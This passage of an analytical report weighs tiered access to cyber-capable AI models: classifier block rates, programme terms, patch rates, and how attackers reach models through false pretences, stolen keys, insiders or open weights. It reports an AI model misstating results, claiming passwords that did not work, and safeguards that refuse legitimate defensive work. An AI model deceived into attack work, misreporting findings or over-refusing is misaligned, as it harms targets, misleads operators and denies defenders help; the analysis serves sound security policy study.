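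The individual percentages are much less certain. Defense Access might let through 3% of similar operations or more than 20%, a difference that would matter to a company estimating the risk of approving the wrong customer. For the default account, ρ is probably close to 1, because the classifier stopped every attempt at the first prompt. If that prompt was identical in all five attempts, the other four added almost no information. With ten blocks out of ten, the true completion rate could still be as high as 28% on the statistics alone.

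The same caution applies to the finding that Red Team Access blocked nothing. Zero blocks in 50 independent trials would still be consistent with a true block rate of up to 7%, and a firm that tests unusual targets could meet blocks that these 10 challenges did not trigger. The intervals also don't account for differences between the challenges and the work in question.

### The four runs that got through

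Under Defense Access, all four runs that were not blocked succeeded, but this may be luck. If the classifiers had let through four runs at random and each had a 68% chance of success, all four would succeed about 21% of the time.

The four runs that weren't blocked may also have been easier. An agent that is struggling keeps trying new commands, so it gives the classifiers more chances to stop it than an agent that finishes quickly. The classifiers would then block more of the runs that were going to fail anyway. If so, the perfect record of the remaining four reflects which runs were blocked and doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 was better at the work under Defense Access.

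A third possibility is that the four unblocked runs came from a challenge with little suspicious text in it, such as one where the model mostly reads files and uses valid passwords. The reported totals don't show which challenges the runs came from. If four unblocked runs fell at random among the 50, they would land in four different challenges 57% of the time and all in the same challenge only about once in 4,600 times. Four unblocked runs in a single challenge would therefore be strong evidence that the task, not chance, was the reason they weren't blocked.

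Opus 5.5 had 34 successes with Red Team Access but only 4 with Defense Access, a drop of 88%. Defense Access still let the model start work, whereas every trial on a default account was stopped at the first prompt. With Defense Access, 46 trials were stopped "at some point", and the model may have done useful work before then.

Suppose that a typical run takes 100 requests and each has the same independent chance of being blocked. If 8% of runs finish without a block, that chance is about 2.5%. The classifiers would then approve more than 97% of requests and still stop 92% of runs. A benchmark that scores only completed operations doesn't show how many requests were approved. An authorized tester could keep the partial results from the stopped runs, and so could an attacker who had obtained Defense Access dishonestly.

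### Why 8% does not measure lost defensive work

CyScenarioBench consists of attack operations, and Anthropic sells Defense Access for other work, so the tier is supposed to score low. If its classifiers were perfect, it would score 0%, and a team analysing malware would lose nothing. The 8% score is therefore closer to a measure of how many attacks get past the classifiers than of how much a defender can do with the tier.

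In the notation used earlier, Anthropic measured P(attack, Defense Access), but a defender needs to know P(defence, Defense Access). The first is very weak evidence about the second. For example, two providers' defensive tiers could both let through 8% of attack operations, while one blocks 1% of incident investigations and the other blocks 60%. They would score the same on CyScenarioBench, but responders could rely on only the first in an emergency.

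The default account's zero has the same limitation. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that its generally available models have "conservative cyber safeguards that block most cyber work". But an October version of the programme's help page says that all users can still review code, patch known issues, look for flaws in their own source code and sort alerts. A software company that mainly needs those things might lose little, though probably not nothing, because Anthropic admits to false positives in secure coding.

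The attack score is the right one for some customers, such as in-house red teams. These teams test a company's defences by attacking them, which is the kind of work CyScenarioBench simulates. With Red Team Access, the model's safeguards would have little or no effect on a team's success at these tasks, and the remaining differences would come from its tools, budget and targets. Defense Access deliberately blocks this work, even though its purpose is defensive. If the company had only that tier, 8% would be a fair first guess at its success rate in simulating an intrusion.

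The hardest cases to judge are jobs that Defense Access permits but that contain the material its classifiers look for. Hugging Face's responders had to submit thousands of an attacker's commands to reconstruct what had happened. Defense Access permits incident response, so such a team would be allowed to do this analysis. The classifiers would still have to distinguish commands the model is reading from commands it is about to run. They evidently recognized attacks well enough to stop 46 of 50 operations, but that result doesn't show whether they could recognize an investigation.

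### Evidence on defensive tasks

Neither company's account of its tiers compares results on defensive tasks run at each tier, which would directly show what each one restores. OpenAI comes closest with its test of vulnerability discovery and report writing, in which Sol beat GPT-5.6-Cyber. But OpenAI reports no score for Sol on a default account, so readers can't tell how much of this work Daybreak Blue restores, or whether the default safeguards had limited it at all.

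The React example compares a default account with trusted access on a defensive request, since the user wanted to check a fix. It shows that the difference can be total for a particular request. But OpenAI chose the example to explain its programme, so it doesn't show how often defenders encounter this difference.

Existing customers' results show that trusted access can be very productive. Partners in Project Glasswing used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The programme's findings, which also include Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, contain more than 33,000 vulnerabilities rated critical or high. According to ETV Bharat, the figures come from a survey of some of the partners, who classified their findings in different ways, and fewer than half said how many flaws they had patched.

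These are results of real defensive work, which an attack benchmark can't provide, but they have no comparison group. The partners had Mythos, relaxed safeguards, their own engineers and privileged knowledge of their code, all at once. They might have found some of the flaws with a public model, since users with default accounts can also search their own source code. The count therefore cannot show how many discoveries depended on the relaxed safeguards.

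OpenAI quotes the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security company with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, as saying that the model took less than a day to complete work that earlier models had not resolved in weeks. He credits both better reasoning and fewer unnecessary refusals. The distinction matters for judging an access tier, because a team that had been losing time to refusals might have gained as much from the old model if it had been trained to refuse less.

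A provider could measure how much each tier helps defenders by using the design Anthropic used for attacks. It would give one model a set of intrusion logs, malware samples and suspected flaws, run it on a default account and at each tier, and have specialists grade the finished analyses. It would also count blocks and refusals separately and include a run without classifiers, so that failures caused by a difficult malware sample were not attributed to the tier.

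Such a test would need more than 10 cases. A tier that blocked none of 50 independent investigations could still have a true block rate of 7%. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1%, the provider would need about 380 different investigations with no blocks. Repeating the same few logs would add much less evidence.

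## Which defenders qualify, and on what terms

Both companies changed their access terms several times in 2026. In April about 50 organisations, all chosen by Anthropic, could use its Mythos models. By December anyone who did security work and had a paid Claude plan could apply for the lowest access tier. But freelance penetration testers, and many companies that use Claude through Amazon's cloud, still couldn't get the access their work requires.

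### From 50 partners to open applications

OpenAI went first, with a February 2026 pilot that made access to riskier cyber work on its GPT-5.3-Codex model depend on the user's identity. Teams that needed a more permissive model could only express interest in an invite-only programme, according to *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed in April. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) names Microsoft, Nvidia and Google among the first partners. The June expansion reached more than 15 countries and added power, water, healthcare and communications companies. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly also got access, although The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* says ENISA's terms were still under negotiation.

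Anthropic selected partners by how much damage an attack on their code could do. IT-Online's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026) reports that, for most partners, the company estimated a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An ordinary hospital would not have met that standard, because it runs such software but doesn't write it. Anthropic had no formal process for deciding who else could use Mythos, and organisations spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

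In August both companies began to reach more defenders through products. OpenAI split Daybreak into Blue and Red and let security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Cisco build its models into their products. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* puts the number of major vendors at 16. Anthropic let Enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. It argued that users with direct access to a model pose the most risk because they can steer it, and that someone who receives only a patch or an alert poses much less. In October Anthropic opened applications for the three tiers.

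Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, arrived in November. Members of all three tiers can use Mythos 5.2, and Enterprise customers outside the programme can run it through Claude Security, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, so some defenders may no longer need to apply to the programme. For example, if an agent's chance of being blocked on each request fell from 1% to 0.4%, the share of 100-request runs that finish without a block would rise from 37% to 67%.

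OpenAI's newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, is harder to get. OpenAI first offered it to a limited number of Red customers, with extra identity and account-security requirements, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which draws on reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch. Blue customers did not get the model and still had the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra.

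### The June suspension

The June 12 export controls applied to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both models. Organisations that Anthropic had already vetted lost access to Mythos 5, which they had only just received.

Fable returned to all users in July, but Mythos came back on narrower terms. On its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic announced restored access for "a set of US organizations" after the government approved it. The notice does not mention partners in other countries, many of which Anthropic had added only at the beginning of June.

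Vetted Mythos users lost access because of controls that followed someone else's bypass of Fable, a different product. An offense score is based on the assumption that the model is available whenever someone wants to run it. A security team that relied on Mythos 5 for incident response would have gone without it for weeks, and a partner outside the United States could not have known how long the wait would be.

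### Conditions of entry in December

The table lists the conditions for Anthropic's three tiers in early December, as given on its help page. API keys are the passwords a company's software uses to connect to the model.

| Condition | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations that test critical systems |
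| Claude plan | Any paid plan, or the API | Enterprise or API | Enterprise or API |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Account security | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least weekly | Phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound traffic, background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
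| Evidence | Identity check and a description of the work | Proof of an established testing team or firm | Authority to test the systems, and a list of work that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Individuals must show a physical government ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. From December 15, Defense Access also requires phishing-resistant login, such as a hardware security key, and no longer allows long-lived API keys.

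Red Team Access is much harder for a small business to get. An established testing firm can qualify with a single credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for reporting a published vulnerability. A firm with no such credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent report or client reference. A freelancer who applies as an individual, however well qualified, can get only Defense Access, which does not cover penetration testing.

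The limits on users also affect large organisations. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 or 25 users, and an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in all its workspaces until it reduces the number. In the two higher tiers, an organisation can add only people from the team named in its application, so a company under attack can't simply add outside specialists to its account.

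**Data retention.** Anthropic keeps prompts and replies from Mythos models for 30 days by default, and the programme normally requires that people be able to review conversations its monitoring has flagged. These are serious conditions for incident response, because intrusion logs can contain passwords, customer records and details of unfixed security weaknesses. Some organisations already have exemptions. Anthropic is also preparing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control, but it was not generally available in early December.

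Amazon Bedrock, through which many companies use Claude, does not yet support this human review. Bedrock customers who want to join must either get a data-retention exemption or use Claude another way, such as through Anthropic's own platform on Amazon's cloud. Switching may require new contracts and security checks before the team can start work.

Approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a security firm needs separate approval for each service it uses its access to provide to customers. The firm's staff may run Claude and deliver finished, reviewed results, but the customer may not prompt the model or see its raw output. In October Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for products that customers operate themselves. By December it accepted applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model, but not for products with an open prompt. Small organisations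 often pay an outside firm to handle their security, so how much the model helps them depends on whether that firm has this approval.

**Government and geography.** Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized Access together with the US government, so the US government takes part in deciding whether a foreign grid operator's red team gets access. Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used. In October Anthropic also listed reasons for turning organisations away from the programme, including a legal environment in which someone could compel access to the model, and customers who are mainly military, intelligence or police bodies. In the second case, Anthropic says it takes "a more cautious approach", which stops short of a ban.

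### Enrolment and waiting times

Project Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations in June. For the tiers that replaced it, Anthropic's help page gives only targets, with no enrolment figures, approval rates or actual waiting times. OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, without separating Blue from Red.

In October Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days, and by December it had shortened the target for Defense Access to two days. Organisations that apply for a higher tier and qualify for a lower one get the lower tier while they wait.

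Two days is still too long in an emergency. Hugging Face's responders finished their analysis in hours once they had a model that would do the work. A company that applies after discovering an intrusion would probably have to start without the model. Access to Mythos through a cloud provider begins about five business days after approval, and a company that Anthropic turns down must wait seven days before applying again. Trusted access is therefore much more useful to organisations that arranged it in advance, which are likely to be the ones that already have a security team.

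### Verified access for life scientists

Biologists have to apply separately, because the cyber tiers leave the biology safeguards in place. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a weaker model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing biomedical research to apply for Mythos through its Life Sciences Verification Program. The 30-day retention rule applies to all Mythos models, so it presumably covers these researchers too. Anthropic's product page does not give the eligibility criteria, security requirements or review time, so these terms cannot be compared with those of the cyber programme.

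### The dispute over gating

Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and head of information security at the security company Aisle, opposes restricting these models but explains the case for it well. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she says the concern is that a capable model could make sophisticated attacks possible for many more people, not that it would help the most skilled state hackers, who already have what they need. Access controls would not stop the most determined attackers, she says, but could raise costs and slow the spread.

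Baloo thinks the controls slow defenders more than attackers. Attackers have no procurement rules, while defenders are short of time, people and tools. Defenders also need to understand how someone would exploit a flaw to judge how urgent it is. She compares the restrictions to the export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which she says mainly delayed defenders. In her view, large organisations can make up for limited access with staff and money, but small companies and public bodies lose a tool that might have compensated for the experts they cannot hire.

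She argues from experience and historical comparison, without measuring who loses how much. Anthropic's conditions support part of her argument. A bank that already runs background checks and manages its employees' devices can meet the Red Team requirements with some paperwork, while a three-person testing firm might have to reorganise its business. Her criticism applies less well to Defense Access, which has far lighter requirements and is open to individuals. Whether gating also slows attackers depends on what else they can use. TechCrunch reports that some researchers think Daybreak Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers who run open-weight models without guardrails.

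Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Axios points out that selective access lets OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both considering going public, earn money from dangerous skills while keeping them from criminals. Security vendors want early access because it could give them an advantage over competitors. The Decoder observes that Anthropic, through Claude Security, sells protection against the kind of attack it warns about. Both companies also give credits to defenders, including $1 billion listed on OpenAI's *Daybreak* page and $35 million from Anthropic for open-source security. These credits help defenders but also get them used to the provider's products. Baloo's employer is a security company with an interest in how freely it can use these models.

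Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, so it loses revenue whenever it excludes a customer who would have paid. Providers' stated fear of misuse is therefore less likely to be only marketing, although scarcity can also make a product seem more valuable.

### The case for fixing important software first

Providers defend staged access by arguing that it protects people who never use the model. In its first report on Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that its partners' software underlies the internet and other essential infrastructure, so fixing that software reduces the risk to everyone who relies on it. The partners have limited time to do this. Anthropic warned in June that competitors could release comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. OpenAI likewise wants trusted defenders to have its models before attackers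 use AI at scale.

Mozilla, for example, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Firefox users could get those fixes by installing an update, so giving each of them Mythos would have helped very little.

For a discovered flaw to protect anyone, though, someone has to confirm it, the developers have to release a patch, and users have to install it. If N is the number of reported flaws, v the share that are real, f the share of real flaws that developers fix and u the share of users who install each fix, then the number of flaws removed from a typical machine is

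N × v × f × u

Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports, 90% of them describe real flaws, developers fix 5% of those flaws, and 80% of users install the updates. A typical machine then has 36 fewer flaws. A better model that doubles the number of reports raises this to 72, while keeping the same model and fixing 50% of the real flaws raises it to 360. The argument for staged access therefore depends heavily on how many flaws developers fix during the head start.

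### What happened to the flaws

The Glasswing partners' total of 129,000 verified vulnerabilities comes from a survey of 33 reports, according to ETV Bharat. CNA says Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. If each report came from a different partner, the survey covers about one in six of the roughly 200 partners, so multiplying by five or six means assuming that the others found just as many. They may well have found fewer, because partners with impressive results had more reason to reply. Most respondents gave no patch counts, so there is no reliable fix rate for the total.

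More is known about the open-source software that Anthropic itself scans, because the company publishes a dashboard and a ledger of its disclosures. By May, developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had disclosed to them, or 14%. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck later analysed the dashboard as it stood on November 2. The counts below come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) and appear to be separate from the partners' 129,000.

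| Stage on November 2 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Found | 37,966 |
| Entered in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Valid, but not yet reported to developers | 193 |
| Reported to developers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The 217 fixes are about 0.6% of everything found, but that comparison is harsh because nobody had checked most of the findings. They are about 4% of the valid flaws Anthropic had reported to developers. Many of those reports were recent, which explains some of the delay. But Anthropic had already reported about 2,300 flaws by VulnCheck's September count, and even if every fix recorded by November came from that group, the fixes would cover only about 9% of it. Developers may have fixed other flaws that the ledger doesn't record.

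People are the main bottleneck. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate flaws. It also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to developers who had asked to receive everything. That gets the information out sooner but leaves the checking to projects that are often run by volunteers.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by early November. He concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are genuine. One project's results can't disprove that average, and cURL may have had fewer serious flaws left to find than most projects. But those reports still took up Stenberg's time.

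The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release enough detail for others to judge its claims. In October the company conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic (2026)). The same day, it launched a free scanner that lets open-source projects request scans and sort through the results themselves.

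OpenAI reports better results for GPT-6 Cyber. It says the model found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox and developed exploits for 948 in the Linux kernel. CyberScoop reports that the software's owners have patched them all. According to TechCrunch, which calls the kernel issues "potential", OpenAI prepared patches for all 948, and the whole effort cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per issue. Developers may find it easier to act on a finished patch than on a report. Firefox and Linux also have many paid developers, so smaller projects might not respond as quickly.

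Even a well-maintained project may never find all its vulnerabilities. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead says that each round with a new Claude model has left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1. If each new model finds flaws that the last one missed, the argument for giving defenders a head start applies again at every release, and a provider could use it to justify restricting its best model indefinitely.

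### Work that each organisation has to do itself

A developer's fix doesn't protect an organisation until the organisation installs it. Publishing the fix can even make slow organisations briefly less safe, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Hospitals and factories often can't update right away because they must first test the change or wait until they can stop a machine. They need to know which patches are urgent and how to protect the systems that must wait. Both depend on their own networks, so the software's developer can't work this out for them.

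The same is true of settings and investigations. If a company leaves a cloud storage folder open to the public, no vendor's patch will close it. After a break-in, someone has to go through the company's logs and work out which passwords the attacker has. One fix at Mozilla can protect millions of people, but each intrusion needs its own investigation.

The upstream argument therefore supports giving software makers first use of a model's ability to find new flaws. It does not justify withholding help with log or malware analysis from other defenders, because they need that help just as much while Microsoft or Mozilla patches its code. To justify blocking it, providers would have to argue instead that they cannot reliably tell an unvetted defender from an attacker.

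Anthropic's October changes fit this distinction fairly well, since the tier for incident response has the lightest conditions and the shortest review. Its new Critical Infrastructure Defense Program goes further by sending engineers to work on site with the people who defend power, water and transport systems. A small water company with no security staff may need those engineers more than a higher access tier.

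## What attackers can run

In December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The simulated company network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

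AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for its tests, and it warns that the results do not reflect performance with those safeguards on, as in the public product. A criminal with an ordinary account faces the same classifiers and refusals as a security team with one. Zero Energy also had no security staff watching for intruders, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The results therefore do not show that anyone with $168 can break into a well-run company.

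A score from a test with safeguards off can overstate what attackers or defenders can do with the model. Whether the model favours attack or defence depends on how far each side's performance falls below that score under its own conditions. The same high score is much better for defenders if safeguards lower attackers' results by 60 points and defenders' by 10 than if the reductions are reversed.

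An attacker can get a model in several ways, which match different test conditions.

| Attacker's option | Safeguards that still apply | Closest test condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model under false pretences | Refusals, classifiers and monitoring of the account | Production model on a default account |
| Stolen customer key or login | Those on the owner's account | The owner's access tier |
| Insider access to a restricted model | Those on the system the insider can reach | The restricted version, with whatever safeguards it has |
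| Open-weight model | Trained refusals, which an attacker can often remove | Safeguards-off test of that model |
| Stolen weights of a closed model | Trained refusals, which an attacker can often remove | Safeguards-off test of the closed model |

An attacker would have to steal a closed model's weights to have roughly what AISI had on Zero Energy, and would still need the hardware to run the model. In the cyber cases Anthropic has published, the thieves took customers' keys, not weights.

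### Hosted models under false pretences

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

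The operators got Claude to take part by lying about who they were and what the work was for. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw and preparing an exploit, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

GTG-1002 used a hosted version of Claude with its safeguards on. The group connected it to ordinary open-source security tools through a custom scaffold, and people supervised the work. Few tests combine these conditions. A test of an unaided agent with safeguards off leaves out both the safeguards the group faced and the human help it had. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the group's requests Claude refused, so outsiders can't tell how much the safeguards slowed the group down.

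The group also lacked a benchmark's automatic checker. Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The campaign's length eventually exposed it. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. The bans may have cut some attacks short, so "a handful out of 30" can't be compared with a test score as a success rate.

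*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger set of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware, and 84% had used it for techniques that help avoid detection. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement, or moving from one machine to another inside a network. Lateral movement is a large part of what tests such as The Last Ones measure, so the tasks in an offense test can differ from an attacker's usual work as well as from a defender's.

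The researchers gave each account a risk score by adding up points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the possible harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

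This sample can't show how often safeguards stop attackers, because Anthropic included only accounts it had caught and had enough detail about. Attackers who gave up after a few refusals probably left too little to analyse, and those who escaped notice are missing. But the study shows that production models gave malicious users some help, and that most of these users had capable tools, since 80% used Claude Code.

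Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes newer cases, from December 2025 to August 2026. One group, whose activity fits public reporting on the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian. The group's agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. Several of the operations ran on publicly available attack frameworks or versions of them, so attackers no longer have to write their own scaffolds.

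All of these attackers used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and it credits those models' safeguards with making them much less useful for attacks. The safeguards may be the reason, but the public had Fable for only about two months of the period, and Mythos was open only to vetted organisations. The finding also depends on Anthropic's ability to detect misuse. If it holds over a longer period, Fable's and Mythos's offense scores would have measured capabilities that attackers were barely using.

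Anthropic adds that none of the operations relied on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and the models mainly saved them labour. A test of whether a model can build a very difficult exploit would not measure most of that benefit.

### Stolen keys and insiders

A thief using a stolen API key faces the same safeguards as the key's owner, which for most customers are the default ones. The thief benefits because the owner pays for the tokens and the activity looks like the owner's until someone investigates.

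Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included political parties and media organisations. This person evidently got a great deal of help despite ordinary safeguards, although an attacker who chooses weak targets can succeed with a fairly limited tool. A thief may also have a larger budget than a defender, who has to justify every long run to a manager.

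What an attacker can do with a stolen key depends heavily on whose it is. In Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5 on simulated operations, the model completed none of the trials on a default account and 68% with Red Team Access. A thief who took over a Red Team customer's account would get that tier's safeguards instead of the default ones, which helps explain the tier's strict account-security rules.

Some criminals want models that are not on sale. One Russian-speaking actor attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a pre-release Claude model. Anthropic says every attempt failed.

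Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that unauthorised users had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but had used it continuously since its release and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. It is unclear which safeguards applied there, so the case can't be matched to a particular test. But it does show that restricting a model to a few approved customers doesn't guarantee that only they can use it.

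### Open-weight models

An attacker who downloads a model's weights can run it without the provider's classifiers or monitoring, and the provider can't ban the attacker. A test of the same model with safeguards off comes closest to this situation. Models with downloadable weights are usually less capable than the best closed models.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates the lag in months. AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face's responders had used, then looked for closed models with similar results and compared release dates.

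| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 70 short cyber tasks, five attempts each | Similar to Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| The Last Ones, 10 runs | Similar to Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Estimated cost of a 100-million-token run | $46 (about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $1.19 |

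AISI concludes that leading open-weight models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap was wider for V4-Pro on The Last Ones, where it did worse than a non-frontier model released seven months earlier.

AISI is also cautious about its network simulations, because it has only a few and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It adds that the estimate does not predict when open models will match the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

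Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the newer open-weight model GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch's own cyber index. This estimate and the earlier one use different measures, so they don't show that the gap has grown.

A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a Chinese model released in July. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model shortly before its weights became public. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, TechInformed reports, while leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest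 closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

Kimi K3 sustained long attacks better than GLM-5.2 in the tests reported in Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 kept track of its progress and recovered from failed approaches. GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages but solved none of the challenges in the same set. Kimi K3 still had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set.

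The institutes tested the US models with system-level safeguards disabled, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. The 44-point gap on ExploitBench is therefore larger than the gap an attacker would find between Kimi K3, which they can download, and the US models they can buy access to. Anthropic's classifiers flagged 407 of Fable's 410 runs on that test. An attacker who can't get past such classifiers may do better with Kimi K3 than with a much stronger hosted model.

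The same notation that separates tasks from conditions can describe this choice. An attacker gets at least the best result among the options within reach:

P(attack, attacker) ≥ max[P(attack, hosted), P(attack, stolen access), P(attack, open-weight)]

Anyone with the hardware can run open-weight models, so these models set a minimum for attackers' capability that no provider's safeguards can lower. Attackers' actual capability can be higher, because they can give harmless-looking work to a strong hosted model and the rest to an open one.

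### The asymmetry argument

Campbell and colleagues argue that safeguards burden defenders more than attackers, because an attacker can pick a model that doesn't refuse, while a defender working under an employer's rules has to use a mainstream product and accept its refusals. They expect the disadvantage to grow as both sides rely more on agents. They measured refusals only for defenders, so their claim that attackers face no constraints is an assumption.

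David Bianco of Talos, Cisco's threat research group, calls the time defenders lose to refusals and blocks a "safety penalty". He thinks closed models were worth the lost time when they were far ahead. But in his view, the newest closed models have tighter guardrails, and open models have now mostly caught up in reasoning. Attackers can choose a model that does what they ask. When a hosted model refuses during a live incident, an analyst has to do the work by hand while the attacker carries on.

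Hosted models blocked Hugging Face's investigation and an open model completed it, which fits this argument well. Other evidence fits less well, including the gap on building exploits, which is still large at 32% against 76%. Bianco also claims that state-sponsored groups moved to self-hosted models after providers banned them, but gives no source. Some may have done so, but several of the attackers in Anthropic's September cases were stealing keys for hosted Claude models, and one spent days trying to reach an unreleased model. They would have had little reason to take those risks if a free download were just as good. Anthropic sees only the attackers who come to Claude, so its cases can't show how many have stopped trying to use it.

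### Open-weight models as a defender's fallback

Defenders can download the same models as attackers, so the asymmetry argument works only if the models are harder for defenders to use. Bianco's main explanation is that most security teams lack Hugging Face's hardware and expertise.

Besides avoiding blocks, a team that uses an open model can, according to AISI, host it privately to keep data away from the provider, adapt it to a particular job, and pay only for computing power. Nobody can change or withdraw a copy that a team already has, so a team with an open fallback could have kept working through the June suspension of Anthropic's models. Downloaded models are still trained to refuse some requests, so a fallback may not do all of the team's work.

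Bianco describes several ways to set one up:

- A team can run the model on its own hardware, which gives it full control. Buying the processors can take months, and few teams have staff who can operate them.
- It can rent hosting for a model of its choice. Dedicated capacity is often scarce, and shared capacity may bring back the host's filters and the worry about who sees the data.
- It can keep a closed model for most work and send refused requests to an open one automatically. This is cheap to start, but the team has to make sure that both models understand a request in the same way.
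- An industry group could pay for a shared model. Its members would have to agree on rules, and during an attack on the whole sector they would all need it at once.

Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, which raises another concern. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that a Chinese model could contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that someone exploits later, but notes that a US ban on such models would have left Hugging Face with only the hosted models that had blocked its work. He wants policymakers to judge models by how they perform in realistic defensive work instead of by country.

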